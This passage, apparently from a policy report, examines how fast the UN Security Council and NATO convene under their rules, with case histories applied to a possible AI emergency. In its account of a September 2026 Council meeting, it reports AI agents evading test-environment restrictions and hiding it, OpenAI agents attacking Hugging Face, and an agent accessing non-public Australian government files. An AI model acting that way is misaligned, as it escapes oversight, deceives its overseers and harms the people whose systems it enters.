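The Procedure of the UN Security Council lists 32 procedural votes from 2000 to August 2025, of which 19 were on adopting an agenda. Four of those 19 came after Russia lost an agenda vote on 25 March 2024 and protested by demanding a vote on each of the next four agendas, all of which the Council adopted unanimously. In the other 15 cases, 10 meetings went ahead and 5 did not.

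Russia had requested four of the five that failed. Seven other members had requested the fifth, a briefing on Syria by the UN's human rights chief in March 2018, which Russia and China opposed. The request fell one vote short. Security Council Report's *The Procedural Vote from 1992 on*, a table of how each member voted, shows that Côte d'Ivoire, Equatorial Guinea and Ethiopia abstained. A yes vote from any of them would have let the meeting go ahead. The human rights chief gave his briefing immediately afterwards at a hastily arranged informal meeting.

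The permanent members were divided in all fifteen contested votes, so the elected members usually decided the result. A government that wants a meeting that a permanent member opposes therefore needs the support of some elected members, and it can usually count its votes beforehand. In 2015 and again in 2016, nine members, enough for a majority, jointly requested a meeting on human rights in North Korea, and nine voted for it.

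In effect, any one member can request a meeting under Rule 2, but nine must support holding it, so the right is weaker than the wording suggests. Members also apply the rule inconsistently. In 2019, China defended a Russian request on the ground that a Council member had asked for a meeting on an existing agenda item. But in 2015, 2016 and 2017 it had voted against meetings on North Korea that members had also requested on an existing agenda item.

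Even a failed request can give a government publicity. In May 2019, when Council members rejected Russia's request for a meeting on Ukraine, its representative spoke for a total of about nineteen minutes before and after the vote, although the Council's guideline is five minutes per speech.

### How fast the Council meets and decides

When a war starts, the Council often meets the same day. It did so over Korea in June 1950, after the United States asked for "an immediate meeting", as Sievers and Daws record. It also met on the day Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and on the day Israel attacked Iran in June 2025. On the evening of 23 February 2022, New York time, it was already discussing Ukraine when Vladimir Putin announced the invasion.

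Other subjects can take much longer. In December 2014 ten members asked for the first meeting on human rights in North Korea, and Chad, as President, convened it eleven working days later. The Council scheduled a meeting on Burundi for 28 May 2019 but held it on 14 June. From 1946 to 1951 the Council exceeded the fourteen-day limit between meetings 23 times, according to The Procedure of the UN Security Council.

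A request for a quick meeting can also fail because of its timing. In May 2019, Russia requested a meeting on Ukraine's new state language law one working day before the date it wanted, which was also the day Ukraine's new president was inaugurated. Six members asked to postpone the meeting, mostly because of the inauguration, though some said they had not had time to study the law. Indonesia, which held the Council presidency, kept to the requested date because it had treated other requests that way. The agenda was then rejected, with five votes in favour, six against and four abstentions.

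Most of the opponents probably disliked the request itself as much as its timing. But members could also complain in a fast AI crisis that they had no time to study the law. An ambassador who does not understand what has happened, and has no instructions, may abstain to be safe, which has the same effect as a vote against the meeting. A government that asks for a meeting within hours would need to send the other fourteen members a short, credible account of the facts with its request.

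Reaching a decision takes the Council longer than convening a meeting. According to Security Council Report, the sponsors of a draft resolution normally give the other members 24 hours to object under a silence procedure. They then submit the final text and, by custom, wait at least another 24 hours before the vote. Members can choose to shorten these periods. On 10 April 2018, the Council voted on a Russian draft, circulated only that morning, about a suspected chemical attack in Syria.

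In February 2025 the United States circulated a draft resolution on Ukraine late on a Friday evening and wanted a vote on Monday. France, speaking also for Denmark, Greece and the United Kingdom, proposed waiting one more day. The proposal got six of the nine votes it needed, and the Council adopted the resolution that afternoon with ten in favour and five abstaining. The nine-vote rule worked against delay here because, once a meeting is under way, the members who want to postpone it need nine votes.

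The Council can also issue a press statement, its quickest form of response, as it often does after a terrorist attack. This is not a formal decision, but all fifteen members have to agree to the text, so any member can block it. Agreement can take weeks on a sensitive subject.

### Requests from states outside the Council

A state without a seat on the Council has a weaker position under Rule 3 than a member under Rule 2, although both rules say the President "shall" call a meeting. On 3 August 2020 Pakistan's foreign minister wrote asking the Council to "urgently convene a meeting" on India's actions in Jammu and Kashmir, which he described as a serious threat to peace in South Asia. Sievers and Daws report that the Council did not hold a formal meeting. Its members later discussed the matter in closed consultations, which Pakistan could not attend.

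They regard this as another implicit suspension of Rule 3. Pakistan could not object effectively, because only Council members can demand a procedural vote, and there is nothing to vote on until the President opens a meeting. Closed consultations also let the members respond without hearing Pakistan or taking a public position.

States outside the Council can get meetings, as Tunisia did in 1961 and Cyprus did in 1974. Their position is much stronger if a Council member adopts the request as its own, because the request then falls under Rule 2 and that member can defend it in the Council. A small state that discovered a dangerous AI incident on its territory would probably do better to telephone a friendly Council member than to write to the President.

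### Ebola and COVID-19

The World Health Organization declared Ebola in West Africa an international health emergency on 8 August 2014. On 18 September the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2177, which called the extent of the outbreak a threat to international peace and security and urged governments to lift general travel and border restrictions.

WHO declared the same kind of emergency over COVID-19 on 30 January 2020. The Council held its first discussion devoted to the pandemic ten weeks later, on 9 April, in a closed video conference. It adopted Resolution 2532, its first on the pandemic, on 1 July. The resolution demanded a halt to fighting in the conflicts on the Council's agenda, more than three months after António Guterres appealed for a global ceasefire.

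The rules do not explain the difference, since any Council member could have requested a meeting under Rule 2 in either case. COVID-19 also soon affected far more countries than Ebola had.

Relations among the permanent members explain more of the difference between the Council's responses to Ebola and COVID-19. Ebola was worst in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, whose governments wanted help, and none of the five permanent members had reason to feel accused. COVID-19 first appeared in China, which had a veto and held the Council presidency in March 2020. The American government blamed China for the pandemic and also attacked WHO, and the two countries argued for weeks over whether the resolution should mention WHO.

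The Council also had clearer ways to help in 2014. The epidemic was concentrated in one region, the UN already had peacekeepers in Liberia, and closed borders were holding up aid workers. In 2020 every government had the same emergency at home, and the Council had no vaccines or hospitals to offer. This may excuse some of the delay, but it doesn't explain why the members took so long to support a ceasefire, which was clearly their responsibility.

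The video conferences may have made it harder to force a discussion. The Council did not count them as formal meetings, so its rules did not apply and a majority that wanted a discussion could no longer outvote an objector in a procedural vote. This can only be a small part of the explanation, because the Council met in person until mid-March and nobody forced a vote then either.

COVID-19 is the more worrying precedent for AI. A serious incident would quite likely begin at an American or Chinese company, so a permanent member would have an interest to protect from the first day. Nine votes would still be enough to hold a meeting, if a member asked for one and the Council could meet formally. Agreeing on a text would probably be harder, given the long argument over resolution 2532.

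### Emergency special sessions of the General Assembly

The General Assembly created the procedure for emergency special sessions in November 1950 with its "Uniting for Peace" resolution, after Soviet vetoes began to block the Council on Korea. The resolution applies when disagreement among the permanent members keeps the Council from acting on an apparent threat to peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression. If the Assembly is not in session, it can meet within 24 hours of a request.

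Either the Council or a majority of UN members can make the request. The Council needs nine of its fifteen votes, and no member can veto the request. In 1950, when the Council had eleven members, it needed seven votes.

The procedure worked quickly when Russia invaded Ukraine. On Friday 25 February 2022, the day after the full-scale invasion began, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that deplored its aggression. On Sunday 27 February the Council voted to call an emergency special session of the General Assembly. Eleven members voted in favour, Russia voted against, and China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained, according to UN News' *Security Council vote sets up emergency UN General Assembly session on Ukraine* (2022). The session opened the next day, and on 2 March the Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw its forces.

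The Assembly voted six days after the invasion, which is fast for a body of 193 members. But the 24 hours begin only when someone makes the request, usually after the Council has negotiated a draft and a permanent member has vetoed it. The Assembly can respond faster to a later crisis on the same subject, because it can suspend a session and resume it when member states ask, as it did over Gaza in December 2023.

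The Assembly can only recommend action in such cases, and Russia did not withdraw. But the vote showed how isolated Russia was and gave a say to states without a seat on the Council. A widely supported recommendation might be more useful against a danger that required many governments to each act at home, such as by inspecting their own data centres, than it was against an invading army. Those governments would still have to be willing to follow it.

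## How outside experts reach the Security Council, including on AI

In an AI emergency, the people who understand it best will probably work for a company, a university or a research institute. None of them has a right to convene the Security Council. A scientist who wants to warn the Council can try to persuade the Secretary-General to write an Article 99 letter, or look for a Council member willing to bring them into a formal meeting or host an informal one.

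### Briefings in formal meetings

Under Rule 39 of its rules, the Security Council may invite UN staff, or anyone else it considers competent, to give it information or help it examine a matter. The rule doesn't require guests to be neutral, so the head of a company can brief the Council on the company's own products. The member organising a meeting usually proposes the guests, and the President reads out their names. If nobody objects, the guests may speak. When a debate on AI opened in September 2025, the members adopted the agenda and admitted the guests without a vote, according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript.

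If a member objects, the Council holds a procedural vote. Nine votes to invite a guest are probably easier to get than nine votes for a resolution, because hearing a guest does not commit a government to anything.

However, Rule 39 doesn't help experts get a meeting called. Guests can speak only once a government has obtained a meeting, and they can't vote or propose a text. They can speak remotely, as several guests at the Council's AI meetings did by video link while the members sat in the chamber.

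### Arria-formula meetings

An Arria-formula meeting is an informal gathering hosted by one or more Council members, often to hear people who do not represent states. It is named after Diego Arria, Venezuela's ambassador, who in 1992 invited the other members to hear a priest from Bosnia describe the war there.

Such a gathering is not a meeting of the Council. Any member can host one without the others' consent, and there is no agenda to adopt, so opponents cannot block it with a procedural vote. They can only stay away or argue. But the members cannot adopt anything there. A company or a state outside the Council still needs a member to host.

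These meetings became much more common as members found them an easy way to raise subjects that the Council would not put on its agenda. Members have accused one another of using them for propaganda, and have argued over whether the UN should webcast them. Some misuse is probably unavoidable, because no member can block another from using the format to mislead. Webcasting gives misleading claims a larger audience, but it also lets outsiders check them.

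Members have used the format for AI at least twice, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Albania and the United Arab Emirates hosted a meeting in December 2023 on AI's effects on hate speech and disinformation. On 4 April 2025, France, Greece and South Korea hosted one on how safe and trustworthy AI could help keep the peace.

Neither meeting dealt with an emergency, but the format could be useful in one. A member could host an informal briefing by scientists in the morning, so that the others knew enough to support a formal meeting in the afternoon. The scientists would have to be willing to speak before the facts were clear, and lawyers might tell those who worked for the company involved not to.

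### Three formal meetings on AI, 2023 to 2025

The Council held at least four formal meetings on AI between July 2023 and September 2026. The country hosting each one held the Council presidency that month, so it controlled the calendar.

| Date | Host and chair | Guest experts |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom: James Cleverly, foreign secretary | Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic; Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences |
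| 19 December 2024 | United States: Antony Blinken, secretary of state | Yann LeCun, Meta; Fei-Fei Li, Stanford University |
| 24 September 2025 | South Korea: Lee Jae Myung, president | Yoshua Bengio, Université de Montréal; Yejin Choi, Stanford University |
| 23 September 2026 | France: Jean-Noël Barrot, foreign minister | Bengio; Sam Altman, OpenAI; Dario Amodei, Anthropic; Clément Delangue, Hugging Face |

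At the first meeting, Cleverly said the world urgently needed to shape the global governance of AI "because AI knows no borders", according to Reuters' *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023). Clark said governments could not leave the development of AI to companies alone. China said the technology should not become a "runaway horse". The United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, presumably with China in mind. Russia questioned whether the Council should be discussing AI.

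The format of these meetings gives members little chance to learn from the experts. Digital Watch's *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, a page of statistics on the December 2024 meeting, counts nineteen speakers and nineteen speeches in two hours and twelve minutes. If that is right, each person spoke once, for about seven minutes on average, and nobody spoke again to ask a question or reply. This may be enough for governments to state their positions on a technology, but it would be a poor way to find out what had gone wrong inside a developer's computers, because that would take questions and follow-up questions from people who knew what to ask.

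In 2025 South Korea hosted a much larger open debate, a format in which states outside the Council can also speak. Lee chaired it as the main event of his country's presidency, and António Guterres was due to brief alongside the two scientists, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). France's delegate wanted AI to serve peace and the common good. David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, said that "super-powerful AI" was about to flood people's lives and politics, and that the only way forward was "resilience", according to the United Nations' *10005th Meeting (PM)*.

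Members disagreed mainly over who should make the rules. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* describes them as divided between central governance and national frameworks. The United States was the most categorical in opposing central governance. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, said the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI.

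The United States had hosted the Council's meeting on AI nine months earlier, under a different US president. This suggests that a government's willingness to bring AI before the Council can depend on who is in office. A permanent right to convene would survive such changes, though its holder might become less willing to use it.

None of the three meetings led to a resolution. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda*, an analysis of the 2025 debate, argues that many UN procedures date from the era of telegrams and that AI evolves faster than diplomats can reach consensus. This criticism is fair of how the Council agrees on texts, but less so of its rules for calling a meeting, under which it has often met within hours. The AI meetings did not test those rules, because their hosts scheduled them in advance as general discussions.

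### The meeting of 23 September 2026

The 2026 meeting was the first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable AI and the possibility of people losing control of it, according to *مجلس الأمن يعقد جلسة رفيعة المستوى حول مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي*, a report by the Egyptian news outlet Sada El-Balad. France used the agenda item "Maintenance of international peace and security", as South Korea had. A government could use the same neutral title for a meeting on an AI incident.

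Before the meeting, a European diplomat told Reuters that these questions clearly fell within the Council's remit. He said the main one was whether algorithms interacting with each other might one day start a war (Newsit, *Οι επικεφαλής του AI ενημερώνουν τον ΟΗΕ*, 2026). This is a narrow answer to the doubt Russia raised in 2023, because an accident that shut down hospitals in several countries might not start a war. Members would then have to decide whether it threatened international peace in some other way, as the Council did with Ebola.

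#### What the briefers asked for

Bengio, a computer scientist and co-chair of a UN scientific panel on AI, told members that the dangers were "real and imminent". He said that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had recently behaved in unacceptably dangerous ways, with some getting around the restrictions on their test environments and trying to hide it. He added that the companies admitted their products could carry catastrophic risks but had offered no convincing technical solution. He wanted people besides its developers to be involved in decisions about the technology.

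Altman, who runs OpenAI, also said that AI companies should not make the most important decisions alone. He warned that people could lose control of AI, or that a person, company or country could use it to dominate others. He called for standards for measuring capabilities, assessing risks, putting safeguards in place and reporting incidents, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*, the fullest press account of the speeches.

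Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the most specific requests. According to Hürriyet Daily News (2026), he asked for:

- agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons;
- common standards for testing AI models;
- stronger systems for evaluation and verification;
- international mechanisms for reporting serious safety incidents.

He argued that the risks were serious enough to concern the Security Council as well as economics and technology ministries. He also promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary, but said no single company could manage the risks.

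Delangue co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes AI models and which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July. He worried less about powerful AI itself than about unequal access to it, between attackers and defenders and between large companies and everyone else. He asked the industry for more transparency and complained that some coverage needlessly alarms the public by portraying AI as human. According to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, he said his company had defended itself partly with a Chinese model because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American ones.

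The four guests were well informed, and the Council heard from both the company whose agents had carried out an attack and the company those agents attacked. But three of the four had commercial interests at stake. Common standards would bind OpenAI and Anthropic's competitors as well as the two companies themselves, and wider access to models benefits a company that distributes them. The guests' advice may still be right, but these interests make the choice of guests important, and under Rule 39 the host largely makes that choice.

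#### Where the states stood

Barrot, who chaired the meeting, compared the moment to the start of the atomic age and urged governments to agree on rules through the UN. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said technology leaders were telling governments plainly that they could not leave it to companies to prevent disasters. He wanted governments to ensure that companies were transparent and to get better at preventing AI accidents.

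The United States opposed a global regulator. Kratsios told the Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," and said that bodies like it should share best practices and help countries build their own expertise. He also rejected rapid progress as a reason to pause. His position was close to that of 2025, but this time he described a useful role for the Council.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. This was the closest any permanent member came to a plan for a fast crisis. But his wording could cover anything from a shared international centre to each government improving its own arrangements, which would require very different things of China.

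Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin in a plausible rendering of the Chinese report, also put human control first.

According to 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, he said that each state should decide on its own controls and that any dialogue should be inclusive, based on consensus and between governments. A dialogue strictly between governments would leave little room for guests like the four who had just spoken.

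Washington and Moscow therefore both wanted to keep AI regulation national, and either could have vetoed a resolution to regulate it internationally. The Polish radio station RMF24 reported in *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* that the meeting produced no international agreement and no common limit on the pace of AI development.

Incident reporting might have been easier to agree on than regulation. Altman and Amodei both asked for it, and it would fit China's interest in emergency response. The American objection to a global regulator does not clearly apply to a system in which governments tell each other about accidents. Arab News reported that before the meeting, the United States and China had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. That suggests Washington saw some value in warnings, although it may have preferred to exchange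 them directly with Beijing instead of through the UN.

Such reporting might cover incidents like the one Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described to reporters in New York that day. Albanese, whose country had no seat on the Council, said an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and accessed non-public files.

### How long the 2026 meeting took to arrange

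RMF24 calls the meeting a "special" session, but France had planned it as an event of its presidency, not as an emergency meeting. France had reserved the date by 1 September, 22 days ahead. ABC Color's *Francia estrena su presidencia de la ONU con debate sobre IA* (2026) reports that the French ambassador, Jérôme Bonnafont, announced a session for the week when national leaders would be in New York, but would not say what it was about. A Ukrainian news agency had reported that it would be about Ukraine.

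The first public word of the Council's meeting on AI and security seems to have come on 14 September, when a French diplomatic source told journalists it was expected (Le Courrier du Vietnam, *IA : potentielle réunion du conseil de sécurité de l'ONU la semaine prochaine*, 2026). News of Altman's participation came out that week. On 22 September, the day before the meeting, a French official gave the full list of speakers (The Brussels Times, *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday*, 2026).

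Nine days passed between the first public mention of the meeting and the meeting itself, but France may have taken much longer to prepare. If the session was originally meant to be about Ukraine, France changed the subject in less than two weeks and found four prominent briefers quickly. If it was always meant to be about AI, the planning probably began in August, when Barrot was already calling for governments to evaluate AI models and share information about them. The dates on the briefers' invitations would help show which explanation is right.

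South Korea's debate a year earlier had a similar schedule with less secrecy. It appeared in the Council's programme of work on 2 September 2025, 22 days before the event, according to Security Council Report's *Security Council Programme of Work for September 2025* (2025). France had no agreed programme, because China and Russia objected to including a briefing on sanctions against Iran. It circulated its own plan for the month, as Sada El-Balad's *فرنسا تركز في رئاستها لمجلس الأمن على الشرق الأوسط وأفريقيا ومكافحة الإرهاب* reports. The AI meeting still went ahead, so a President can evidently hold such an event without a formal programme.

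Waiting for the leaders' week meant that foreign ministers attended and the briefers had a much larger audience than they would have had in July. But the meeting took place about two months after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which is too late to help anyone respond to an ongoing incident.

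## NATO Article 4: the rule and its nine uses

NATO's 32 members have a firmer right to consultation in their own organisation than states outside the UN Security Council have there, since those states can ask for an urgent meeting and not get one, as happened to Pakistan in 2020. Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty says the members "will consult together whenever, in the opinion of any of them ...". Members have invoked the article nine times, first in February 2003, almost 54 years after the treaty was signed.

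### What the article requires

Any one member can start consultations. Bakhtadze notes in *Consultation in NATO and Its Legal Aspects* (2021) that it need not be the member in danger. A large ally could therefore request consultations on behalf of a small one that was afraid of provoking its neighbour, but so far every request has come from countries fairly close to the danger that worried them.

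A member can invoke Article 4 on its own opinion, just as the Secretary-General can invoke Article 99. Article 4's wording is slightly stricter about timing, because it applies when a member "is threatened", while Article 99 covers anything that "may threaten" peace. This has made no difference in practice. Turkey's first request was about an Iraqi attack that might follow a war that had not yet started, and the other allies consulted anyway.

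Article 4 is worded broadly enough to cover many kinds of threat. According to CEPA, an American think tank, the drafters included it to cover European members' colonial interests, and unlike Article 5 it has no geographical limit. CEPA adds that its scope has grown to include terrorism and organised crime. The text does not require the threat to come from a hostile government, so an AI system that nobody controlled could presumably qualify if a member considered it a threat to its security.

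Article 4's main legal advantage over Article 99 is that the duty to consult is in the treaty itself, whereas the Security Council's duty to meet comes from Rule 3. But the duty is easy to meet, because any of the three levels of consultation NATO describes would seem to satisfy it: exchanging information and opinions, telling allies what a government has done or may be about to do, and trying to agree on a joint policy or action. Turkey asked for a meeting in July 2015 partly to inform the allies of measures it was already taking.

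Article 4 does not name a body or set a deadline for consultation, though in practice the allies consult in the North Atlantic Council. The discussion does not have to lead to a decision or action.

The article does not mention a formal request either. Read literally, it requires the allies to consult as soon as one of them feels threatened, however that ally tells the others. The allies have developed a practice of invoking it formally, which makes its uses much easier to count than those of Article 99. NATO keeps an official list, and other counts mostly agree with it. CEPA counted seven uses before the two requests of September 2025.

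Bakhtadze notes that an active participant in the Partnership for Peace, NATO's cooperation programme for non-members, can also consult with NATO if it perceives a direct threat. This arrangement is separate from Article 4.

### Article 5 and ordinary meetings

Article 4 commits NATO members only to a discussion. People often confuse it with Article 5, under which the allies treat an attack on one as an attack on all and pledge to assist the member attacked, although each decides for itself what help to give. NATO's *Collective defence and Article 5* presents that pledge as the treaty's core purpose.

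None of the nine uses of Article 4 has led to Article 5. Allies have invoked Article 5 only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they bypassed Article 4 when they did so, according to Bob Deen of the Clingendael think tank in The Hague, quoted in AP's *Explaining NATO’s Article 4 after Estonia sought consultations over Russian airspace violation*. This record gives little support to the view of the Human Security Centre, another think tank, that Article 4 consultations are a possible "preparatory phase" for Article 5.

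An Article 4 meeting is harder to distinguish from one of the Council's ordinary weekly meetings, where members can raise any subject that concerns them. On Wednesday 20 August 2025, for example, the ambassadors discussed security guarantees for Ukraine, according to European Pravda's *North Atlantic Council led by Rutte discuss security guarantees for Ukraine* (2025). The discussion was part of preparing for a meeting of military leaders that afternoon and was unrelated to Article 4.

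An Article 4 request mainly adds urgency and publicity. Deen says it lets an ally put a threat on the Council's agenda urgently. An ally could probably get the same discussion by calling the Secretary General, NATO's chief official, who chairs the Council. But by making a formal request, a government shows the public and the adversary that it feels threatened, and makes it awkward for the other allies to stay silent.

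The weekly meetings probably explain much of the long gap before 2003, but they can't explain all of it. The Council itself recognised in the early 1950s that its members consulted too little on international issues, and nobody invoked Article 4 even when the Suez crisis of 1956 severely divided France, the United Kingdom and the United States. In 1995 Stanley Sloan, an analyst at the US Congressional Research Service, predicted that the article would become central now that the Cold War was over, but nobody used it for another eight years.

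### The nine uses

Turkey has made five of the nine requests. The table follows NATO's list, with some outcomes taken from Bakhtadze and Harvard University's Belfer Center.

| Request | Cause | Time to meeting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, 10 February 2003 | Fear of attack in a war over Iraq | Same day | Defensive measures, authorised on 19 February |
| Turkey, 22 June 2012 | Syria shot down a Turkish jet | Not listed | No joint measure listed |
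| Turkey, 3 October 2012 | Syrian shells killed five Turkish civilians | Not listed | Patriot missiles, after a separate request on 21 November |
| Poland, 3 March 2014 | Russian aggression against Ukraine | Not listed | Further talks with Ukraine and Russia; some allies sent forces to the Black Sea |
| Turkey, 26 July 2015 | Terrorist attacks in Turkey | Two days | Declaration of solidarity |
| Turkey, 28 February 2020 | Air strikes killed Turkish soldiers in Syria | Same day | Declaration of solidarity; sources differ on added air defences |
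| Eight allies, 24 February 2022 | Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine | Not listed | Stronger defences on the eastern flank |
| Poland, 10 September 2025 | Russian drones entered Polish airspace | Same day | Operation Eastern Sentry, launched on 12 September |
| Estonia, 19 September 2025 | Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace | Four days | Joint warning to Russia |

The eight allies in 2022 were Bulgaria, Czechia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Slovakia.

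NATO's list gives no separate meeting date for four of the nine cases. In the other five, the Council met on the same day as the request or up to four days later. In 2020 it met on the day of the request, according to C4Defence's *NATO Council Meet Today Upon Turkey’s Request for Article 4* (2020). In 2015 it issued its statement on 28 July, two days after Turkey's request.

Sources disagree about who requested the 2014 consultations. The Belfer Center names Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, but NATO names only Poland. NATO is probably right about the formal request, because Bakhtadze cites an announcement in which NATO's Secretary General called the meeting a response to Poland's request. Latvia and Lithuania may have supported Poland or made similar requests. One request is enough, so whether they also asked made no legal difference, but NATO did list all eight countries that requested consultations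 in 2022.

### Turkey in 2003

NATO members were already arguing about how to protect Turkey when Turkey first invoked Article 4. The United States was considering war with Iraq, Turkey's neighbour, and in December 2002 it suggested six measures NATO could take if war came. According to RFE/RL (2003), an American-funded broadcaster, the package the United States submitted in mid-January also covered the use of NATO assets in a campaign against Iraq and a possible peacekeeping role afterwards. The United States had to drop both.

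On 6 February 2003 the Council considered a proposal to start planning Turkey's defence. Members did not agree, so they put a set of decisions under a silence procedure until the morning of 10 February, according to NATO's *Consultations on measures to protect Turkey* (2003). Belgium, France and Germany then objected, which blocked the planning. Turkey's ambassador responded by invoking Article 4, the Los Angeles Times reported in *3 in NATO Block Defense Aid to Turkey*.

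The three objectors accepted that they had to defend Turkey but objected to the timing. They thought early preparations would influence the Security Council's debate on Iraq and undermine the search for a peaceful solution, and they wanted to wait at least until UN weapons inspectors reported on 14 February. Guy Verhofstadt, the Belgian prime minister, said he would not embark on "a logic that leads to a military operation". Sources familiar with the three governments' positions also told RFE/RL that the threat might be less immediate than Turkey's supporters claimed.

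The other sixteen allies were losing patience. One NATO official complained that the objectors had first asked to wait for an inspectors' report on 27 January, then for a report by the American secretary of state on 5 February, and had now picked another date. The practical reason for starting to plan was that defences take time to arrive. General Harald Kujat, who chaired NATO's Military Committee, briefed the Council that afternoon on a schedule that allowed 30 days to set up Patriot missiles fully. Planning did not commit anyone to a war, and waiting could have left Turkey exposed for the first month of one. But the objectors were worried about the political message, and they were right that preparations send one.

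The Council was already meeting on the subject, so Article 4 did not speed up the meetings. RFE/RL counted the emergency meeting on the morning of 10 February as the fifth. The Council met again that afternoon, for twenty minutes the next evening and twice on 12 February, without reaching agreement. After the afternoon briefing on 10 February, NATO's Secretary General, George Robertson, said Turkey's concerns were legitimate and the threat was real, but there was no consensus (Robertson (2003), in *Statement to the Press*).

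On 16 February, Robertson concluded that the Council could make no more progress, and the allies moved the question to the Defence Planning Committee, where France had no seat because it did not take part in NATO's integrated military structure. The committee also worked by consensus, and Belgium held out for thirteen hours until the others added passages supporting the UN's efforts to find a peaceful solution. The committee then asked for military advice on sending early-warning aircraft, missile defences, and chemical and biological defences. It authorised the measures on 19 February, nine days after Turkey's request.

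France had to consent to moving the question. According to NATO's later account, all the members agreed to the move, so the allies did not override a veto. France let them take the decision in a body where it did not have to vote for the measures. A right to convene could not have forced France to agree, and the method would not have worked if France had wanted to stop the measures altogether.

According to NATO, the committee agreed to the planning on 16 February "as a consequence of the Turkish request". But by then it had other reasons to act. The United States had been pressing for the same measures for weeks and was prepared to help Turkey outside NATO. The inspectors had delivered the report that the objectors wanted to wait for. The United States had also dropped two other demands, one to move some of its troops from the Balkans closer to Iraq and the other for extra security at its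 bases in Europe.

Turkey's request may still have helped by making the proposal look less like an American plan for Iraq. A government that opposed the war could more easily agree to protect an ally that had asked for protection. Robertson's new proposal of 12 February, which dealt specifically with Turkey's defence, fits this explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that the objectors gave way once the Americans had asked for less. Records of what Belgium and Germany told Robertson between 10 and 16 February would be the best evidence of which mattered more.

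### The Patriot missiles of 2012

The civil war in Syria led to Turkey's requests in 2012. Turkey asked for a meeting in June, after Syrian air defences shot down a Turkish jet, but soon said it would settle the matter only through diplomacy, according to Kommersant's *Как применялась 4-я статья устава НАТО*. It asked for consultations again after Syrian shells killed five Turkish civilians on 3 October.

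Turkey asked NATO for Patriot missiles on 21 November, seven weeks after it had invoked Article 4 in October. NATO lists this as a separate request, and later agreed to deploy the missiles. The deployment therefore seems less closely connected to the October request than short summaries tend to imply.

The October talks could have helped lead to the missile deployment. By November the allies had consulted twice that year about Syrian attacks on Turkey, so they already knew the problem and Turkey's account of it. But the danger, or Turkey's view of what it needed, could also have changed in the seven weeks after the October talks. The consultations probably contributed to the deployment if the ambassadors discussed missile defence in October, but they were mostly background if Turkey first raised the idea in November.

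In 2003 the request for military help came before the use of Article 4, and in 2012 it came afterwards. A member can therefore ask for help or invoke the article without doing the other. This is useful to a frightened government, which can invoke the article to call the allies together before it knows what it wants from them.

### Poland and Estonia in September 2025

About twenty Russian drones entered Polish airspace on 10 September 2025. Poland invoked Article 4, and the Council held consultations the same day, partly because the ambassadors already had a meeting scheduled that Wednesday and could use it for the Polish request. On 12 September NATO launched Eastern Sentry, which added European aircraft and other defences along the alliance's eastern flank.

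The Council took longer to meet after Estonia's request. Estonia said three Russian fighter jets spent twelve minutes in its airspace on Friday 19 September, which Russia denied. Estonia invoked Article 4 that day, and the Council met on Tuesday 23 September.

The weekend may explain part of the delay, although NATO can meet at weekends, and its Defence Planning Committee talked for thirteen hours on a Sunday in 2003. The allies probably saw less need to hurry because the jets had already left. Italian F-35s serving with NATO's air-defence mission in the Baltic states had taken off to intercept them, according to a briefing recorded by the United Nations. The mission was already in place, so the pilots did not have to wait for the ambassadors to meet.

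Estonia got a meeting at the UN a day sooner than at NATO, although the Security Council has a weaker duty to meet and Estonia had no seat on it. The Council held an emergency meeting at Estonia's request on Monday 22 September, according to JAMnews' *Georgia, the EU and 50 countries condemn Russia for violating NATO airspace*. Several of Estonia's NATO allies were on the Council and could support the request. Estonia could also expect less from the meeting, because Russia would veto any resolution against itself. Estonia's foreign minister used it to read out a joint statement on behalf of 50 countries.

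At NATO the next day, Estonia got a public declaration from all 32 members. The *Statement by the North Atlantic Council on recent airspace violations by Russia* held Russia fully responsible for the violations and warned that the allies would use "all necessary military and non-military tools" to defend themselves. The allies promised to strengthen their defences, but the only operation they named was Eastern Sentry, which had begun eleven days earlier.

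Poland and Estonia therefore invoked Article 4 over the same country's actions within nine days, but only Poland's request was followed by a new operation, Eastern Sentry. This suggests that consultation alone does not produce military measures. The comparison is imperfect because the Polish incident involved many more aircraft. Eastern Sentry was also already meant to protect the flank that includes Estonia, so the allies may have seen no need for a second operation.

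It is also unclear how much Poland's request contributed to Eastern Sentry. Two days is little time to plan an operation from nothing, so commanders may have had plans or available aircraft before the ambassadors met. Russian aircraft or drones had also recently entered the airspace of Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Norway and Romania. None of these countries had invoked Article 4 over it, yet the operation covered the whole eastern flank. The consultations could still have helped by giving all the governments an early chance to object or approve. This might have saved a few days compared with waiting for the next weekly meeting, but in Poland's case the weekly meeting was the same day.

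### Measures that might have come anyway

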